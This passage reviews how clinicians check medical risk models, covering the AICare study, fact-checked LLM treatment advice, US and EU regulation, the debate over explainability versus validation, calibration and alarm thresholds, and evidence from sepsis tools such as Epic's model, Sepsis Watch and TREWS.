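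The researchers tested AICare on 16 clinicians in China, including nurses and medical students. Thirteen estimated the risk that a patient on long-term dialysis would die within a year, and three estimated the risk of preterm birth in women carrying more than one baby. Each assessed five past patients with AICare and five from a static summary of the same kind of record. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary. The researchers deliberately included patients whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly. No one saw the prediction without the checking tools, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

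Clinicians reported a lower workload with AICare, averaging 41.6 on a standard 100-point questionnaire compared with 47.5 without it. Their confidence in their assessments rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. AICare did not save time overall. Among the 12 clinicians with usable screen recordings, a case took an average of 118 seconds with the tool and 113 without it. The nine seniors took 18 seconds longer per case with AICare and the three juniors took 36 seconds less, but neither difference was statistically significant.

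The researchers compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, all from one kidney department. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct assessments:

| Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five seniors | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Three juniors | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| All eight | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so confidence rose without a clear rise in accuracy. The paper reports that the model alone was 80% accurate on the department's ten cases, compared with 72.5% for the clinicians using it, so the team did not achieve complementary performance by Fok and Weld's standard. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the paper also reports that five of the ten patients died and that the model identified 66.7% of them, which is impossible.

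The screen recordings suggest that seniors checked more than juniors. On average, seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and switched between the patient's history and current values 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. They also paged through the list of factors about twice as often. The researchers call this behaviour "adversarial verification" because the seniors treated the prediction as a hypothesis to test. Juniors used the display to organise their own analysis. One resident, for example, looked at the overall risk curve first to judge how the patient would do over the next year.

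This fits the drop in juniors' accuracy, and the researchers warn that inexperienced clinicians may accept the tool's output without checking it. But three juniors are too few to establish a pattern, and it is unclear who they were. The paper defines juniors as people with five years' experience or less. It reports results for three juniors in the kidney department, but its participant list includes only one person there who meets that definition. Hovering over a value also shows only that someone looked at it, not that they found a mistake.

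The interviews give better examples of what clinicians could catch. A chief physician noticed that the written summary named a digestive disease as a cause when the patient's record had a zero for it. She verified the claim in the strict sense, by comparing it with the record, and found it false. Another chief physician distrusted the model because it gave high importance to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, and she thought this didn't fit medical knowledge. She may have been right, but she was judging plausibility. A third doctor saw the unexpected weight on sodium and a hormone called PTH as a reason to reconsider which tests she usually looked at.

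Clinicians also named things that no display of the record could help them check. A resident pointed out that the model couldn't account for swelling or subtle changes in a patient's mental state, which a doctor notices at the bedside.

### Splitting advice into claims

The AICare researchers recommend linking each statement in a written summary to the data behind it. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea in cancer care. The method splits a language model's treatment advice into separate claims and links each one to a guideline document where a doctor can look it up. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, applies the method to medical questions more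 generally.

In the randomized trial, 356 clinicians each gave 21 ratings of trust, for a total of 7,476. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with the linked claims. The standardised difference, which is the change in the average rating divided by the spread of the ratings, was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining the advice.

The results that Adams and colleagues summarise are all about trust, so they don't show whether clinicians chose better treatments or how many opened the links.

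Sources show some promise. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. It also cites a warning against measuring trust alone, because people who saw answers one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

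Hussain and Lam (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, conclude that clinicians may rely too much on a model even when they have tools designed to help them appraise it. They gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each case, the software showed a model's predictions for the patient alongside results from a simulated clinical trial, so the physicians had separate evidence to check the model against.

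Links to guidelines also cover only part of the reasoning. Suppose a model recommends a drug because a guideline recommends it for tumours with a certain mutation. A doctor can check that rule in the guideline, but needs a link to the laboratory report to confirm that this patient's tumour has the mutation. This second link, to the patient's record, is closer to what users of a risk model need.

### What American and European law requires

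FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient.

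Developers can still sell software that fails this condition, such as an opaque heart-failure model, but they have to satisfy the rules for medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts decision-support software that meets all the conditions and regulates the rest as medical devices.

The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Outputs should also include patient-specific context, according to the National Law Review. Only this context would help a clinician discover the false valve entry, since the other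 information is the same for every patient.

Under the guidance, software for time-critical decisions may also not count as allowing independent review, because checking takes time, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA hasn't said which decisions are time-critical. Responding to an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest presumably is, but acting on a prediction of heart failure months ahead probably isn't, because the doctor has time to check the patient's record.

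Software previously had to offer a list of options to be exempt from the FDA's device requirements. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will no longer enforce those requirements on software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other conditions. If Fok and Weld are right about the maze with three exits, a doctor may find a single recommendation harder to check than several options with the evidence for each.

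Separate federal rules cover certified medical-record software. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must let selected users activate predictive tools and must support "source attributes", which are standard facts about each tool. These include its intended use, unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Users must be able to access a plain-language version of these facts from the software. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, AI products from record vendors have had to disclose 31 attributes since 1 January 2025.

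The California Attorney General (2026) compares these disclosures to a nutrition label. A doctor could learn from them that a model's training data included few patients like hers, but they contain nothing about the individual patient she is treating.

A proposed federal rule, HTI-5, would remove even this requirement, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The agency's reasons are that the disclosures have no demonstrated clinical usefulness and that the White House wants less regulation of AI. The first reason is a fair challenge to supporters of the requirement, who would need to show that clinicians read the disclosures and make better decisions because of them.

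The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including medical-device software that needs an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions that state its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Neither article expressly requires the system to show the evidence behind each prediction. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

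Article 86 comes closest to Lipton's conditions. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. But it covers only the uses listed in the annex, which include emergency triage of patients but not disease prediction in general. A patient whose family doctor acted on a heart-failure score would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under it.

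## Checking how well the model performs where it is used

A clinician can check whether a patient has valve disease, but checking a predicted risk of 56% requires comparing many predictions with what later happened. Some philosophers and medical researchers think trust in a model should rest on such tests rather than on explanations. Their critics agree that hospitals should test models but doubt that good results are enough to justify trust.

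### The argument from reliability

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain, because they have evidence that the treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London argues that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Without proof of some offsetting benefit, he writes, a blanket preference for simple models is "simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*).

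Medical history gives this argument some support. For decades, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the argument into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

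- Developers have compared the program's answers with known solutions and with real data.
- The results do not depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Similar systems have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts in the field have judged the system and approved it.

None of these requires a doctor to follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a second program can make the first transparent, because the doctor then has to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to an untested explanation. It is weaker when an engineer can delete the highlighted codes and see whether the prediction changes, and it doesn't apply to the final sum in RETAIN, which is part of the model itself. Durán and Jongsma say reliabilism does not require transparency, but they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient,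 for showing that an algorithm is reliable.

Even when a prediction is reliable, doctors may disagree about what to do. For example, an algorithm might detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would consider it safer to give antibiotics immediately, while others would consider it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

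In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) consider rigorous validation a more direct way to build the trust that explanations are supposed to bring, and they oppose requiring explainability. They still think explanations are useful for studying how a model behaves across many patients. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases.

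### What a good test result can hide

A test can miss a rare fault. Suppose a model badly underestimates the risk for a type of patient that makes up one in 2,000 of those the clinic sees. A test on 3,000 patients would include one or two of them on average, and would have a 22% chance of including none. Even if the test included two and the model got both wrong, the overall accuracy would hardly change.

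An average can also hide unfair treatment. A model that finds 80% of all heart-failure cases might find 90% in most patients but only 40% in a group with a fifth of the cases. The result may also no longer hold if staff change how they enter diagnoses after the test.

Kwon and colleagues warn against relying only on a machine, because doctors have to take full responsibility for what happens to the patient. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they can't fully explain. That seems right, but only if the doctor knows when the machine is likely to fail.

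*Data over dialogue*, a thesis that the philosopher Joshua Hatherley submitted in 2023 and posted online in 2025, gives a longer reply to London. In one chapter, which is an article, Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that accuracy improves patients' health only if clinicians respond well to the predictions. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes, especially when they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand and use could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one they ignore.

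The thesis also argues that opaque models damage the conversation between doctor and patient. A patient may ask why she in particular is at risk of complications after surgery. If the risk estimate came from such a model, the doctor can't answer, and the patient may begin to doubt the doctor's competence.

These worries are reasonable, but addressing the first requires a different test. Researchers can compare patients' outcomes with and without the model to see whether patients do better when clinicians use it. A readable model has to pass the same test, since doctors can misuse that too. Hatherley has since defended post-hoc explanations, which this chapter criticised, so the dispute is not between two fixed camps.

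Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can have both. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and may produce results that are already out of date. An explanation could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before running a trial, which would save time and money. But they could also discard a good model because its explanation was unfamiliar.

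Cinà and colleagues also think that Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about explaining single predictions apply mainly to images. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch of pixels what the model recognised there, but a glucose value in a medical record has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust that prediction. This check works only if the explanation is faithful, however, and the experiments on structured data give little sign that clinicians catch many errors this way.

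### Testing before anyone sees a score

A clinic considering a heart-failure model should begin with external validation, which means running the model on past patients from a place or period it was not trained on. Kwon and colleagues trained RetainEX on 65% of their patients, chose its settings with 10% and tested it on the other 25%. All of these patients came from the same Korean insurance sample, so the AUC of 0.954 does not show how well the model would perform at a clinic with different patients or coding habits.

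*Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They found that a network could achieve good results by using misleading cues. For instance, if one hospital has sicker patients and its scans look different, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. A model of medical records could likewise recognise a hospital from a code that only its specialist clinic uses.

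The test needs enough patients who develop the disease, and statisticians often recommend at least 100. If one patient in 100 develops it, the test needs about 10,000 patients in total. A small clinic would have to combine its records with those of neighbouring clinics.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the software runs on live records and stores its predictions without showing them to staff. The researchers then wait for the outcomes. This can reveal problems that are hidden in archived data. For example, a diagnosis dated 3 March may not have been entered until 20 March, so it would appear in the archive but would not have been available to the model on the day of the visit. The trial also shows how many alarms staff would get each day, and how many would be for patients whose doctors had already ordered a heart scan.

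In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's predictions, so they can't alter the outcomes. Such a trial can be slow, since a model that predicts heart failure within six months needs at least six months of follow-up. It also doesn't test how clinicians would respond to the predictions, so a good result justifies only a careful launch, ideally one that compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool.

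### From a score to a risk

Suppose the model passes these tests for ranking, but its developers trained it on one case for every ten controls, while only one patient in 100 has the outcome in the clinic. If the model gives a patient there a risk of 50%, that figure is far too high.

For example, if 20 of the 100 cases in the training data got this score, then 20 of the 1,000 controls, or 2%, must have got it too, because a score of 50% means equal numbers of cases and controls got it. The clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome. If the score is as common there as in the training data, both among patients with the outcome and among those without it, then 20 of the 100 and 198 of the other 9,900 get it. The real risk at this score is therefore 20 out of 218, or about 9%.

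The general rule uses odds, the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of no outcome:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds in the clinic ÷ odds in the training data)

For this patient, the calculation is 1 × (1/99 ÷ 1/10), or 0.101, which again gives about 9%. Other scores change as follows:

| Model's prediction | Corrected risk, 1 patient in 100 has the outcome | Corrected risk, 3 in 100 have it |
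|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 24% |
| 80% | 29% | 55% |
| 95% | 66% | 85% |

In a model like RETAIN, correcting for the clinic with one case in 100 means subtracting 2.29 from the constant b. Every patient's rank and every code's contribution stay the same. An explanation could therefore be faithful and need no correction while the predicted risk beside it was wrong by a factor of five.

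The rule assumes that the developers chose patients only by whether they had the outcome. Kwon and colleagues also matched patients on sex, age group and number of visits, so their model could not learn how much more common heart failure is at 80 than at 50. Changing one constant will not correct this.

The clinic has to check the model's calibration on its own patients by comparing the predicted and actual numbers of cases. If they differ widely, a statistician needs to refit the model to local data. The comparison should be made separately for patients at low and high predicted risk, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out overall.

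### Setting the alarm

If the software sends alarms, someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers them. Kwon and colleagues report that the threshold with the best F1 score was near 0.2. This disappointed them because they thought an ideal model would separate the two groups at around 0.5.

F1 combines precision and recall, and a little algebra turns it into

F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (cases + all alarms)

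Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 2p to the top of the F1 fraction on average, and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. For a well-calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. This is at most 0.5, so a low threshold doesn't by itself mean that the model is faulty.

However, 0.2 looks too low for RetainEX. It would imply a best F1 of only 0.4, and a model with an average precision of 0.818 should do much better. The model may have underestimated risk around that point, even for the study's own mix of patients.

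The threshold also means something different in a clinic. After correction, a prediction of 0.2 corresponds to a risk of 2.5%, so about 39 of every 40 patients with exactly that prediction would be false alarms. The share of false alarms is lower across all flagged patients, because those with higher scores are more likely to be cases. But if the threshold catches 75% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else, the clinic with 10,000 patients gets 75 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so about four out of five alarms are false.

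Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm, which F1 doesn't measure. A clinic willing to accept nine unnecessary heart scans for each one that finds a case would set the alarm at a corrected risk of 10%, by the same reasoning as for ovarian tumour surgery. This corresponds to an uncorrected prediction of about 0.52, not 0.2. The clinic would then have to check that it has enough scanning appointments.

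### Patient groups and later years

The clinic should repeat the tests of ranking, calibration and missed cases for each important group of patients. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, says trust should rest on performance. It asks developers to report results for relevant subgroups, look for gaps and tell users where predictions are less reliable.

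It is difficult to check how well a model performs for small groups of patients. If only ten patients from a minority group develop heart failure and the model catches seven, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A clinic that finds no significant difference between groups may have too few patients to detect one. *Data over dialogue* cites the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who compares using a model on poorly represented groups to prescribing a drug outside its approved use. The comparison is useful because a doctor who follows it will treat the model's general accuracy as weak evidence for these patients.

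After launch, problems will probably appear first in the inputs. Staff can track how often each code appears and how many alarms the software sends each week. A sudden fall in hypertension codes more likely reflects a change in the record system than an improvement in the population's health. The clinic also needs outcomes to check calibration, but these take longer to arrive.

The model can look less accurate when its predictions lead to effective treatment. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and treatment prevents ten of the expected 30 cases. Only 20 patients develop the disease, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If developers retrain it on these results without recording the treatment, it may then underestimate the risk for similar patients, much as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. The clinic therefore has to record what doctors did after each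 alarm.

It also shouldn't count on individual clinicians to catch what the tests miss. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human oversight of medical AI often becomes cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. Clinicians can still report odd predictions, but somebody needs the time and authority to investigate them.

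### Three sepsis tools

Hospitals have used sepsis models for years, so these models provide some of the best evidence on how performance in testing relates to performance in use. They make predictions for hospital patients over hours, not months, but their inputs come from medical records.

The best-known failure is a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American vendor of medical record software. Epic told hospitals that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time,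 or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

A local test exposed a weakness that the vendor's figures had not, which supports the argument for relying on measured performance. Many hospitals were already using the tool, so a model's reputation and wide adoption are not enough to show that it works well.

Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read, but outsiders couldn't inspect it because the company kept the details private. *Data over dialogue* uses the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between this deliberate concealment and the opacity of a network too complex for anyone to follow. A simpler model would not have prevented the concealment, and disclosing the weights would not by itself have revealed that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

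Developers can improve such tools. The updated proprietary sepsis model that stayed accurate on predictions made before treatment began is apparently the next version of Epic's model. Its AUCs were much higher.

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, which uses a recurrent network, in its emergency department in 2018. Nurses on a rapid-response team watched a dashboard that coloured patients by risk, and phoned the emergency doctor about those who seemed to need attention. The dashboard did not explain the scores. Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020), who studied the tool's introduction, attribute its acceptance to the developers defining the problem with the staff, building relationships with them, respecting doctors' discretion and continuing to ask for feedback. Several of these researchers had helped to build the tool, so they were not neutral observers, but their account shows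 that clinicians will use a deep model without explanations when it is introduced and used in a way that suits them.

Valan and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, Summa Health in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, much higher than that of Epic's first model in Michigan. However, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.177 to 0.252, largely because sepsis is rare among emergency patients. The study measured predictions on past patients, so it can't show whether the tool saved lives there.

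The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 people at five American hospitals. When it raised an alert, a clinician could open a page showing the signs that triggered it and record whether they suspected an infection. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, according to Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022).

In a companion study, the same team examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign patients at random. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients with clearer symptoms, or on shifts when they had more time for everyone, and adjustment can't remove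 all such differences.

In interviews, clinicians who used TREWS described it as a partner rather than a replacement for their judgment. Most had little understanding of machine learning. They came to trust the system because they had experience with it, colleagues endorsed it, they saw evidence that it worked, and it left the decision to them. The page of signs may also have helped, but no one compared TREWS with a version that gave only the alert.
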